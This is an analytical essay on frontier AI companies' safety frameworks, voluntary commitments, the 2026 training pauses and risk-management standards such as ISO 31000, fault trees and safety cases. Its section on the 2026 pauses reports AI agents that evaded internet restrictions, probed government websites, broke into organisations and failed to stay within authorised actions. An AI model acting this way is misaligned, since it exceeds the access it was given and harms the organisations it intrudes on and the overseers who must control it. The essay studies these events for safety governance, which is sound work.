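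Other companies' clauses have fewer conditions. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model if its abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Meta treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means a model might never count as critical if another company had already built an equally dangerous one.

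The reasoning behind these clauses is sensible up to a point. If a terrorist can already get help with a biological weapon from one model, another company achieves less by refusing. But Williams and colleagues show that before relying on this reasoning, a company would have to judge the abilities of a rival's model and the strength of safeguards it cannot fully see, when companies struggle to assess their own. Even if it judged correctly, the terrorist might not know about the rival's model, or might get more from using both models together.

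The reasoning is even weaker for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%, so the second model adds almost as much risk as the first. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company convincing a regulator that it should be allowed to cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

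Small adjustments can also add up. If developers take turns accepting 5% more risk than the current level, the risk is 63% higher after ten turns. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival would slow this increase, but the least careful developer would still determine the minimum level of protection.

A fixed baseline would help because a company could no longer use a rival's latest release to make its own model look harmless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons uses a fixed baseline. It is based on which experts a team would have had to recruit if it had only the best models of 2023.

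### What the 2023 signatories could show

The White House commitments of 2023 are a good test of whether developers neglect burdensome promises when nobody is checking. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, splitting the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024.

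The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, took the top six places. Companies scored lowest on the promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI got any points on it, while the other 11, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

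The 11 companies may have protected their models without publishing how. They had promised to secure their weights, not to disclose their methods, and a detailed description might help a thief. Some of them barely develop models, so the promise hardly applied to them. The study also cannot show whether the companies that scored well did anything they would not have done without the pledge.

The study does establish that the public had no good way to find out. This matters for the game because a low chance of detection can make even a severe penalty ineffective. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies should report what they have done. The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar gap because, according to the news site PYMNTS, signatories do not have to publish their audit results.

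### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against the sceptics is that two developers voluntarily stopped some of their work in summer 2026. Six months earlier, in February, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier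 training for several weeks.

In late September OpenAI went further and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model. News agencies differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

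These decisions slowed OpenAI down and probably reduced its revenue, and it had no guarantee that its rivals would wait. A strict version of the erosion argument, in which a developer always races unless somebody punishes it, cannot easily explain these decisions.

But few of the pauses appear to fulfill an earlier promise. The clearest candidate is OpenAI's decision in August to suspend some work on GPT-6 Astra, since its framework already required safeguards during the development of a Critical model and the model might have been one. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI may have done more than it had promised. The framework's 2025 update set no thresholds for long-range autonomy or undermining safeguards, and listed them only as subjects for research. A model that strays beyond its authority seems closer to these than to the three risks OpenAI tracked. Anthropic's policy explicitly left pauses like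 its own to the company's discretion.

So most of these decisions seem to have been responses to something that had already gone wrong. Responding late is much better than carrying on, but it protects the public less than a promise that works in advance. It depends on somebody discovering the incident, and PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into that summer never noticed. A two-week pause also shows only that a leading developer can stop briefly after a public embarrassment, not whether it would stop for a year because of a worrying test result that nobody else had seen.

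Outside pressure may have made the pauses easier to choose. Staff are perhaps the most important source of pressure, because they know what is happening inside the company and are hard to replace. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his equity had vested and warned that AI could kill everyone, as NDTV reported. Anthropic's policy lets staff report breaches anonymously and bars the company from using non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. However, since July the company has been required to show its fully unredacted risk reports to only 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. At OpenAI, managers reportedly left staff warnings unanswered for months before the Hugging Face attack.

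Customers and investors have more money at stake but usually know much less. Their role in the pauses is unclear. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anyone who invests at that price has good reason to fear a disaster, but also to want the next model on sale.

### Telling revision from erosion

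A framework should change as its developer learns more, and some changes are easy to defend. Anthropic's first policy required a round of tests every three months. In October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it then extended the interval to six months. It explained that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. Better tests justify a longer interval, even if changing it after a missed deadline invites suspicion.

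A change Anthropic made in May 2025 is harder to judge. Its ASL-3 security already did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state, and Anthropic extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the model's refusals, and that the few employees who might be able to steal the model added little to the risk. That may well be correct, but Anthropic announced eight days later that it was activating ASL-3, so it had relaxed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

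A useful test of a change to a safety rule is whether the developer would have made it for the same reason if the old rule had been easy to follow. For example, a developer that discovers its evaluation measures the wrong ability should replace it, even if the evaluation is easy to pass. A rival's progress, however, is not evidence about how dangerous the developer's own model is. It may still be wise to take the rival into account, but a developer that loosens a rule for this reason is choosing to accept more risk and should say so.

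The February 2026 rewrite was largely erosion by this test, though Anthropic was unusually candid about it. The company told Business Insider that it made the change because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. It also promised to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. Williams and Freund, who at first disliked the rewrite, concluded that honesty about such limits is better than a commitment the company would not follow. They are right, but that honesty does little for anyone who relied on the old pledge.

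Outsiders cannot see a company's motives, so they need a record of how its commitments change. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened commitments without a clear justification, and that observers cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless changes are logged. Anthropic's record is a good model. Anthropic (2026) keeps every dated version of its policy on a public page, gives reasons for the changes, and lists the shortfalls it found in the first year. Since May 2025 it has also linked a marked-up comparison for each small update, though not for the much larger February rewrite.

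A better record would state, for each change, how close the newest model in development was to the relevant threshold, whether a launch was due, who approved the change and who objected. Anthropic's page has an entry of 10 February about the AI R&D-4 threshold and one of 24 February about the rewrite, but readers have to work out for themselves that the rewrite removed that threshold. Somebody other than the developer should also keep a copy, so that the company cannot edit the record unnoticed.

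Pauses also need conditions for resuming that an outsider can check. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Unless the company first writes down which safeguards it means and what test result would be good enough, it can end the pause whenever it feels confident.

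## Enterprise risk management and safety risk management

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI could resume training whenever it felt confident enough. Formal risk management bases such decisions on criteria set in advance. The best-known general procedure is ISO 31000, which ISO confirmed in 2023 and now lists for revision.

### The ISO 31000 process on one example

Suppose a developer has built an AI agent that finds flaws in software and writes code to exploit them. Security teams want it to help repair their own systems, but criminals would like to use it to attack hospitals.

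The developer begins by settling the scope, the context and the criteria. The scope should probably include the agent's tools as well as the model, since a model that can run programs is more dangerous than the same model only answering questions. The context includes the agent's likely users, the relevant laws and the other people it could hurt. Ziosi and colleagues stress that developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. The criteria set out how much risk is acceptable. The developer might decide not to release the agent if a criminal of ordinary skill could use it to shut down a hospital's computers.

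*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) recommends doing most risk management work before the final training run. Some safeguards take a long time to build, and a team that starts a week before launch will be under pressure to compromise.

The next step is identification, the search for what could go wrong. A criminal might persuade the agent to do things it normally refuses, or a thief might copy the weights and remove the refusals altogether. The agent might also attack a system without being told to. Published lists of AI risks help the developer find familiar dangers. To find unfamiliar ones, Campos and colleagues want both staff and outsiders to explore the model without a fixed list. The developer then enters each risk in a register, along with the name of the person responsible for it.

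In the analysis step, the developer estimates how likely each event is and how bad it would be. The ISO standard *Risk management* (2018) defines likelihood broadly, allowing subjective judgments and plain words as well as probabilities. A firm with no accident record can therefore still use the process, but it can also write "unlikely" in the register without further analysis. The developer should estimate the risk both before and after safeguards, and the second estimate is the residual risk. ISO notes that controls do not always have their intended effect, so the developer should have skilled attackers test its filter before assuming that it reduces the risk much.

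Evaluation compares the residual risk with the criteria. Suppose the testers get past the filter in an afternoon, and the agent then breaks into a replica of a hospital network. Under its own criterion, the developer should not release the agent in this form. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends listing the possible decisions in advance, such as strengthening the safeguards, withholding the release or stopping development. Without such a list, a bad result may lead to discussion but no decision.

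Treatment is whatever the firm then does about the risk. The developer could restrict the agent to vetted security companies, which would make an attack on a hospital less likely. But treatment in ISO 31000 also includes options that don't reduce harm, such as accepting the risk or transferring it to somebody else. For example, the developer could buy insurance, which would protect its finances but not the hospital's patients.

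After treating a risk, the developer analyses it again, and it continues to monitor the agent after release. Better prompts and new tools can make a model more capable without further training, so test results may be out of date within months. At every stage, the developer keeps records and consults the people affected. Consultation means asking for views that could change the decision, so a meeting with hospital managers after the developer had fixed the launch date would hardly count.

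### Who does the work

In most large companies, the board oversees risk management and executives carry it out. These companies usually divide the remaining work using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA).

The first line is the managers who build and sell the product. They own its risks, so the research lead in charge of the hacking agent would be responsible for the danger to hospitals. The second line is risk specialists, who help the research lead, monitor her work and challenge her estimates. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the first two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

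A chief risk officer often leads the second line. Campos and colleagues argue that this executive should be accountable for the risk management process without owning any of the risks, because someone who has to meet a launch date is badly placed to judge whether the launch is safe. The IIA's model allows the chief risk officer to report directly to the board, and some regulators require it.

The IIA accepts that the second line is never fully independent, because its staff are still part of management. Internal audit's independence is better protected. The board hires and fires the head of audit, approves the audit plan and meets the head of audit without executives present. Auditors also may not give assurance on work they recently managed. If the head of audit had spent the last year managing the developer's risk register, the board would need someone else to examine it.

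The board also sets the firm's risk appetite, the amount of risk it is willing to take to pursue its objectives. How a developer's directors define that appetite matters because an executive might use it to justify releasing the agent.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies the model to AI companies and collects the main criticisms of it. First-line managers have often had stronger incentives to make money than to reduce risk. Second-line specialists may lack the skill to challenge them, or may see only what the first line chooses to show them. If three groups are watching the same risk, each may assume another has dealt with it.

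The skills problem is probably worse at a frontier developer than at a bank. Few people can tell whether a test has revealed everything a new model can do, and many of them work on the model. Moving some of them into the second line would help, but it would take them away from the work that brings in the developer's revenue.

Bad news can also fail to reach executives. Campos and colleagues point out that managers at each level have reasons to pass on good news and filter out the rest, so executives can sincerely underestimate risk. They recommend protected channels for anonymous reports and a culture in which nobody suffers for raising a concern. But a channel is useful only if someone acts on the concerns people raise, as reports of unanswered warnings at OpenAI suggest.

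### Guidance that leads to no certificate

The enterprise risk management framework from COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a well-known American counterpart to ISO 31000. COSO is a group of accounting and auditing associations. Eight to Late's *The illusion of enterprise risk management* (2012), a blog review, quotes COSO's definition of a process that runs across the whole enterprise and keeps risk "within its risk appetite". The process is meant to give reasonable assurance that the organisation will achieve its objectives. The framework is particularly relevant to boards because it ties risk closely to strategy.

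ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies ISO 31000 to AI. It lists affected communities and society at large among the people a firm should consider, along with customers and suppliers. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also published in 2023, divides the work into four functions. "Govern" sets up responsibilities and policies, "map" identifies the risks in context, "measure" assesses them and "manage" deals with them. NIST also asks firms to trace effects on individuals, communities and society.

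ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, COSO's framework and NIST's framework are all guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against them. A developer that says it "follows ISO 31000" or "aligns with NIST" has told the public very little, because no certifier has checked the claim. Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, but it covers the firm's whole management system, and risk management is only one part of that.

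### Whose losses count

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A risk can therefore be good or bad, so a surge in demand and a lawsuit both count. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which helps committees write safety into other standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues use ISO 31000 to structure their work on frontier AI but give Guide 51 priority on content, because the main aim of that work is to protect people.

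In enterprise risk management, a death matters to the extent that it affects the firm's objectives, while safety risk management aims to prevent deaths regardless of who bears the cost.

The methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable differ in the same way. A firm can calculate its risk-bearing capacity, the amount of risk it can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. Safety engineers often use the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose the hacking agent could cause hospital deaths that would cost its developer $1 billion in lawsuits. A very rich developer could bear that loss, but a safety engineer would still insist on a cheap filter that prevented half of the deaths, because the filter is practicable.

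Enterprise risk management and safety risk management lead to similar measures for many ordinary accidents, since preventing the accident is often the cheapest way to avoid the lawsuit. They diverge when the harm falls mainly on people outside the company. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that most risk management techniques were developed to protect a particular person or company.

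### The capped-loss calculation

An example with invented figures shows how far apart the two approaches can be. A developer worth $500 billion is considering a release that would increase its profits by $20 billion but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of harm to the public. If the catastrophe happens, the courts will hold the developer liable for all of the harm.

| | The firm | Society as a whole |
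|---|---|---|
| Gain from the release | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss in a catastrophe | $500 billion, everything the firm has | $10 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $5 billion | $100 billion |
| Net result | Gain of $15 billion | Loss of $80 billion |

Because the firm cannot lose more than it has, its expected loss is 1% of $500 billion. A careful enterprise risk manager who advised only on the firm's finances would recommend the release. Damage to the firm's reputation would not change her advice, because a bankrupt firm has no value left to lose.

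With these figures, the release is profitable for the firm if the chance of catastrophe is below 4%, but worthwhile for society only if it is below 0.2%. Between these thresholds, a firm can follow its risk process correctly and still approve a release that the public should refuse. The gap appears only when the possible harm exceeds the firm's assets. If the worst outcome were a $400 billion loss, the firm would bear all of it, and its expected loss would equal society's.

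The economist Steven Shavell worked out the theory in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which studies parties who cannot pay fully for the harm they cause. In one example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, simply because the utility has only $100 million to lose. Shavell found that such firms tend to take on too much dangerous activity and spend too little on making it safe.

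The invented release also illustrates the second problem. Suppose a $3 billion safeguard would cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Society's expected loss would fall by $50 billion, far more than the safeguard would cost. But the firm's own expected loss would fall by only $2.5 billion, so a firm that looked only at its own finances would not buy it.

So far the firm has been liable for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would treat the safeguard as proper care, the firm can spend $3 billion on it and escape liability. It then keeps $17 billion instead of $15 billion, so it buys the safeguard. This is consistent with Shavell's finding that negligence gives poorly funded firms a stronger incentive to be careful. But the firm still goes ahead with the release, and society still loses $33 billion.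 The negligence rule gives the firm a reason to carry out the activity more carefully, but no reason to consider whether the activity is worthwhile.

The calculation leaves out customers' gains from a good AI model. If those gains exceeded $80 billion, the release would be worth the risk. It also leaves out that executives don't want to kill people and may die in the catastrophe themselves, and the 1% probability is uncertain. These points affect how often real firms will face the problem, but it still arises because the firm's accounts omit $95 billion of expected harm.

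### Insurance, charters and wider objectives

Liability insurance looks like the obvious remedy. A fair premium for full cover would be 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. That is five times what the developer expected to gain, so it would drop the release.

The firm, however, has no good reason to buy this policy, because $95 billion of the $100 billion premium would cover harm that it could never pay for anyway. Shavell shows that firms in this position may rationally buy little insurance or none. A government could make the insurance compulsory, which in Shavell's model leads firms to decide correctly whether to go ahead. Shavell (2005) also analyses a minimum asset requirement, which addresses the same incentive. In an earlier article, he warns that such a rule would exclude some firms that could pay for the harm they are likely to cause but not for the worst case.

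Compulsory insurance can also make firms less careful if the insurer can't see how careful each firm is and charge careless ones more. A fully insured firm then has no financial reason to be careful, and may take less care than an uninsured firm that could lose everything. Shavell gives the example of an insurer that may be unable to tell how well a nuclear utility trains its operators. Similarly, an insurer could probably confirm that an AI developer has a filter, but would struggle to tell whether the safety team had enough time to test it.

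An insurer that promised to pay $10 trillion but didn't have it would be judgment-proof too, so insurance is more useful for a $5 billion cyberattack than for the largest catastrophes. Shavell reviews other remedies, including direct safety regulation and criminal penalties, and suggests that a combination would work best because each has its own faults.

A second reply is that some developers have a legal duty to consider more than profit. Anthropic is a public-benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. In the example, if the directors gave losses to outsiders even a sixth of the weight they gave the firm's own, the outsiders' losses would count for about $16 billion, and the $15 billion gain would no longer justify the release.

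But the law gives directors a lot of discretion in striking this balance, and under Delaware's statute, which governs Anthropic, only shareholders can sue to enforce it. The charter also doesn't stop directors from underestimating risk. If they count every outsider's loss in full but optimistically put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, they will expect $10 billion of harm and $20 billion of profit, and will approve the release.

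The third reply is that the firm can choose its objectives. ISO notes that objectives can have different aspects and categories, so a developer could make public safety one of its objectives. Any threat to the public would then be a risk to the firm's objectives, and the ISO 31000 process would have to address it. This reply is correct, so a developer does not need to abandon ISO 31000 to manage safety well.

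Enterprise risk management doesn't settle how a firm should weigh safety against its other objectives. A developer that lists safety beside growth can still decide that growth matters more. To prevent this, it would need to treat safety as a limit that other objectives cannot override. Campos and colleagues argue that in principle regulators should set that limit through a democratically legitimate process, as they do in aviation, because the public bears the harm. Until regulators do so, the developer sets the limit and can change it.

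### Whether enterprise risk management works

Banks are the best-known test of risk management, because they had invested heavily in it before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. Schuett attributes the crisis partly to widespread risk management failures. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), written by supervisors from five countries, assessed which practices had worked in the early stages of the crisis. The CFO's *Stress test* reports that this review covered 11 large financial firms, and that a significant failing was that banks lacked a full picture of their own risks.

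According to Hedge Fund Law Report's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Observations on Risk Management Practices*, the firms that did noticeably better shared information more effectively across the business, valued their own assets more rigorously, and managed their cash and capital more effectively. This is modest evidence that the quality of risk management matters. But the sample was small, and the supervisors judged the firms' practices already knowing which firms had done well. They also reported in March 2008, six months before the worst of the crisis, so they could not see which practices would survive it.

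The accounting scholar Michael Power drew a much harsher conclusion in *The risk management of nothing* (2009), arguing that a poor understanding of risk appetite was part of the "intellectual failure" behind the crisis. Boards tended to treat appetite as a single number for the whole organisation, but traders, auditors and regulators want very different amounts of risk. Power thought firms should debate these disagreements openly.

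Power also objected to what he called the "logic of the audit trail". As Eight to Late explains the argument, enterprise risk management encourages firms to produce detailed controls and documents that an auditor can check. This work is comforting and takes a lot of effort, so firms spend less time on the uncomfortable task of imagining what else could go wrong. Power added that each firm manages the risks inside its own boundaries and may overlook how its fate depends on what happens to others. He thought that enterprise risk management provides security, at best, only in certain states of the world.

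This criticism applies quite well to AI. A developer could have a complete risk register, with an owner for every risk, and still miss a danger that arises only when its agent interacts with another company's agent. However, Power's essay is an argument rather than an empirical study, and the supervisors' comparison gives some reason to think he was too pessimistic, since firms with better information did better. He suggested learning from business continuity management, in which specialists from different fields plan how to keep an organisation running through a disaster.

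Research on firm value is more encouraging but less relevant. Schuett found one study that linked the lines model to financial results. In it, Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi examined the 500 largest companies in Denmark and found that those that followed first- and second-line practices more closely tended to perform better financially. Good risk management may have caused the better performance, or profitable companies may be able to afford more risk managers.

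In any case, this result is little reassurance about safety. The developer in the capped-loss example increases its value by going ahead, even though others bear part of the risk. If risk management helps firms find profitable gambles at other people's expense, it could raise both firm value and public danger.

Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether the three lines model reduces harm, but there is some evidence on internal audit alone. Carcello and colleagues surveyed heads of audit at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones. Managers of the audited units perceived a larger fall in risk. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents said that their organisation used the three lines model, but companies can copy the model from each other without knowing whether it works.

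Better evidence will be hard to get because researchers cannot easily assign risk departments to companies at random. Studies that compare firms with and without enterprise risk management may also not measure a consistent difference. Arena (2010) describes enterprise risk management as fluid and poorly defined, and notes that it can mean different things even within one organisation at different times.

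### How safety engineers analyse an accident

Nuclear and aviation engineers start with the accident they want to prevent. One of their main tools is the fault tree, a diagram that traces the accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A fault tree for the hacking agent, again with invented numbers, illustrates the method.

Suppose the accident is that a criminal breaks into a hospital with the agent's help. The criminal can get that help from the public version, if both the agent's refusals and the developer's filter fail, or from a stolen copy with no safeguards. If the refusals fail in 10% of criminal campaigns, the filter fails in 5%, and the failures are independent, both fail in 0.5%. If a stolen copy is available in another 0.1%, the criminal can get help in about 0.6% of campaigns. If the hospital's own defences then fail half the time, the chance of a break-in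 is about 0.3% per campaign.

An event tree works forwards from the break-in. Suppose staff fail to notice it in time in 20% of cases, and the backups fail in 10%. Both failures happen in 2% of break-ins, and the hospital then loses its systems for long enough to endanger patients. Probabilistic risk assessment combines the two trees. With 1,000 criminal campaigns a year, this gives 1,000 × 0.3% × 2% = 0.06 dangerous shutdowns a year, or about one every 17 years.

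The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the two safeguards fail independently. If any trick that fools the filter also gets past the refusals, both fail in 5% of campaigns instead of 0.5%, and a dangerous shutdown happens about every two years. A developer could draw the tree in a day and would then know to test whether one trick beats both safeguards, even if it trusted none of the other numbers.

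The method has limits for frontier AI. Makers of valves and pumps can collect failure rates over many years, whereas AI developers often have to ask experts to estimate each step, for which Campos and colleagues suggest structured surveys. Unlike valves, criminals study safety systems to find ways around them, and a sufficiently capable AI agent might do the same. Since people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, the tree will always have missing branches. An aircraft becomes dangerous when it flies, but Campos and colleagues note that an AI system could escape control during training, so the developer needs the analysis before the product is finished.

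Safety engineers use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that the public version of the agent does not materially increase the danger to hospitals. This would follow from smaller claims that criminals cannot get past the safeguards, that thieves cannot steal the weights, and that the developer would notice an attack quickly. The developer must provide evidence for each smaller claim, explain why that evidence is good enough, and state what it has assumed.

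A safety case covers only its stated use. A case for giving the agent to 50 vetted security firms would rely on the vetting, so the developer would need a new one before offering the agent to everyone.

A safety case also puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must give positive reasons to believe that the system is safe. If the developer can't, the system isn't approved. Campos and colleagues think this burden becomes essential once a model is clearly capable of serious harm, because testing its abilities can then no longer show that the risk is low. They also wrote in early 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated a way to give high assurance of safety for large language models. Strictly requiring a convincing case could therefore have stopped the most capable models. Some people would see that as the purpose of the requirement, and others as a reason not to adopt it.

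The people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, and they can easily assemble 200 pages of evidence for a conclusion they already hold. The case therefore needs a skilled reader who is free to reject it. In safety-critical industries, that reader is often a regulator. If the only readers are the developer's own executives, they would have to turn down the $15 billion to reject the case.

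## Company frameworks set against risk-management practice

The complaint that companies' frameworks fall short of this discipline dates to October 2023, when Siméon Campos published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, a month after Anthropic released its first policy. Campos was then helping to write AI standards at ISO/IEC and at CEN-CENELEC, the European standards organisations. He argued that risk management is meant to show that risk is below an acceptable level, so ignorance counts against the developer. Engineers can argue that a nuclear plant has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a large catastrophe because they know how reactors work and fail. Nobody understood large language models well enough to make a similar argument about them.

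Campos's main objection was to vague thresholds. In its policy, Anthropic wrote that a model at its third safety level, ASL-3, was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. "Unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, which are very different levels of danger, and after an accident nobody could tell whether the company had managed the risk badly or had bad luck. Definitions of dangerous abilities had a similar problem. Under one proposed threshold, a model would count as dangerous if it made most people with a life sciences degree about as good at developing a bioweapon as specialists with PhDs. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10% of them.

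He also found no thorough procedure for identifying hazards, although accidents such as Chernobyl had surprised the engineers responsible. He criticized what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company race ahead to stop less careful companies from winning, noting that every developer thinks it is one of the good ones.

Campos's own numbers were weak. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew for the annual chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction, and several gave answers above 1%, with some as high as 5%. He proposed a better exercise, in which an independent body would choose a balanced panel and publish its method. Events since then do little to test these estimates. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and even if the annual risk were 2%, there would be about a 97% chance of no extinction in the following year and a half.

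Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, had already defended the idea in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). In his reply to Campos, he agreed that the existing policies were insufficient but thought the real disagreement was about politics. He expected that writing such policies into law would make stricter laws easier to pass later, because AI's growing economic importance would keep giving legislators new opportunities. Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version and doubted there would be time to correct it. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good policies could reduce risk dramatically but that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

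Legislators in the EU and California have since built on company frameworks, as Hubinger hoped, though it is too early to know whether stricter laws will follow. Campos's view of the policies themselves has held up better so far. He had asked for evidence that voluntary policies become more ambitious within a few years. Anthropic instead dropped its pledge to pause, the conditions of which Hubinger had called "very clear".

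### The Oxford comparison

Campos had mostly compared ISO 31000 with a short outline of what such policies should contain. In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues published a fuller comparison of the actual frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. Campos was one of the memo's 23 authors, so it is not an independent check on his post, but it is much more favourable to the companies.

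The biggest difference is in how risks are identified. Standards give a firm a procedure for finding risks, whereas most company frameworks start from a finished list. OpenAI does state its criteria for listing a risk, which must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Requiring measurability is awkward because it could exclude even a very serious danger if nobody yet knows how to test for it. Meta comes closer to the standards, since it holds workshops with outside experts to look for emerging risks. Firms that follow ISO 31000 must also consider the limits of their knowledge and the reliability of their information. The five companies' frameworks tend to omit this, although the risks they cover are highly uncertain.

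To analyze risk, the companies rely mainly on tests of what a model can do, and their frameworks seldom explain how to turn test results into the risk estimates that the standards require. For example, to estimate the risk from a model that passes 70% of a set of hacking exercises, the developer would also need to know how many criminals would use the model, how often its safeguards would stop them, and how much damage the rest would do.

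ISO 14971 holds medical device makers to a stricter rule, letting them reuse the analysis of a similar device only if they have systematically evaluated how the differences could create a hazard. Meta chooses its tests partly by looking at comparable models, and Anthropic tests a model more thoroughly if it is notably more capable than earlier ones. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether AI companies examine differences between models as carefully.

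Under Guide 51, a firm treating a risk should first make the design itself safe, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users. For an AI model, safe design might mean leaving dangerous biology papers out of the training data, while a filter would be a guard and a warning in the manual would be information. The companies list many possible safeguards but rarely explain how they will put them into practice. OpenAI is an exception, with a plan for choosing safeguards and deciding whether they are sufficient. The standards also stress that a firm must give risk management enough people and money, but most of the frameworks are unclear on this.

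The company frameworks improve on the standards in several ways. Microsoft first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs deeper tests only if it finds them, an efficient approach that does not appear in Guide 51. Google tests its models with the kinds of extra tools users are likely to add, so that it does not underestimate the models' abilities. Some frameworks include channels for reporting serious incidents, which neither ISO 31000 nor ISO/IEC 23894 explicitly covers. External testing, misuse filters and staged releases are also rare in the standards. An engineer who had only ISO 31000 would know to analyse a model's risk, but would have to devise her own way of finding out what the model can do.

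### How SaferAI graded the companies

Unlike Ziosi and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues at the risk management group SaferAI graded the frameworks. Their December 2025 paper, which Campos also co-wrote, covers the 12 that companies had published under the Seoul commitments. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had promised a framework but not published one, so the sample leaves out the companies that did worst.

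The criteria come from the proposal Campos and colleagues made earlier that year, under which developers track two indicators for each risk. A key risk indicator measures the danger, for example by a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator measures the protection, for example by how often attackers get past the safeguards. The developer sets a threshold for each in advance. If the model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the control threshold, and if they can't, the developer must pause until they do.

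This resembles an ordinary if-then commitment, but the developer must also show, using a model of how the harm would happen, that the two thresholds together keep the residual risk within its stated tolerance.

In the hacking-agent example, with the same invented figures, criminals run 1,000 campaigns a year and can get the agent's help in a share *p* of them. The chance that a hospital's defences fail is 0.5, and the chance that a break-in ends in a dangerous shutdown is 0.02, so the expected number of dangerous shutdowns is 1,000 × *p* × 0.5 × 0.02 = 10*p* a year. A developer that tolerates one shutdown every 50 years, or 0.02 a year, therefore needs *p* to be no more than 0.2%. A stolen copy is available in 0.1% of campaigns, which leaves 0.1% for criminals who defeat the safeguards on the public version. The control threshold is therefore one safeguard failure in 1,000 campaigns, a fifth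 of the 0.5% rate in the fault tree. The risk threshold would be the lowest test score at which the agent could break into a hospital network.

Stelling and colleagues turned the proposal into 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups. They scored each company on each criterion, from 0% if its framework did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A firm promise scored higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

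| | Median company | Best company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
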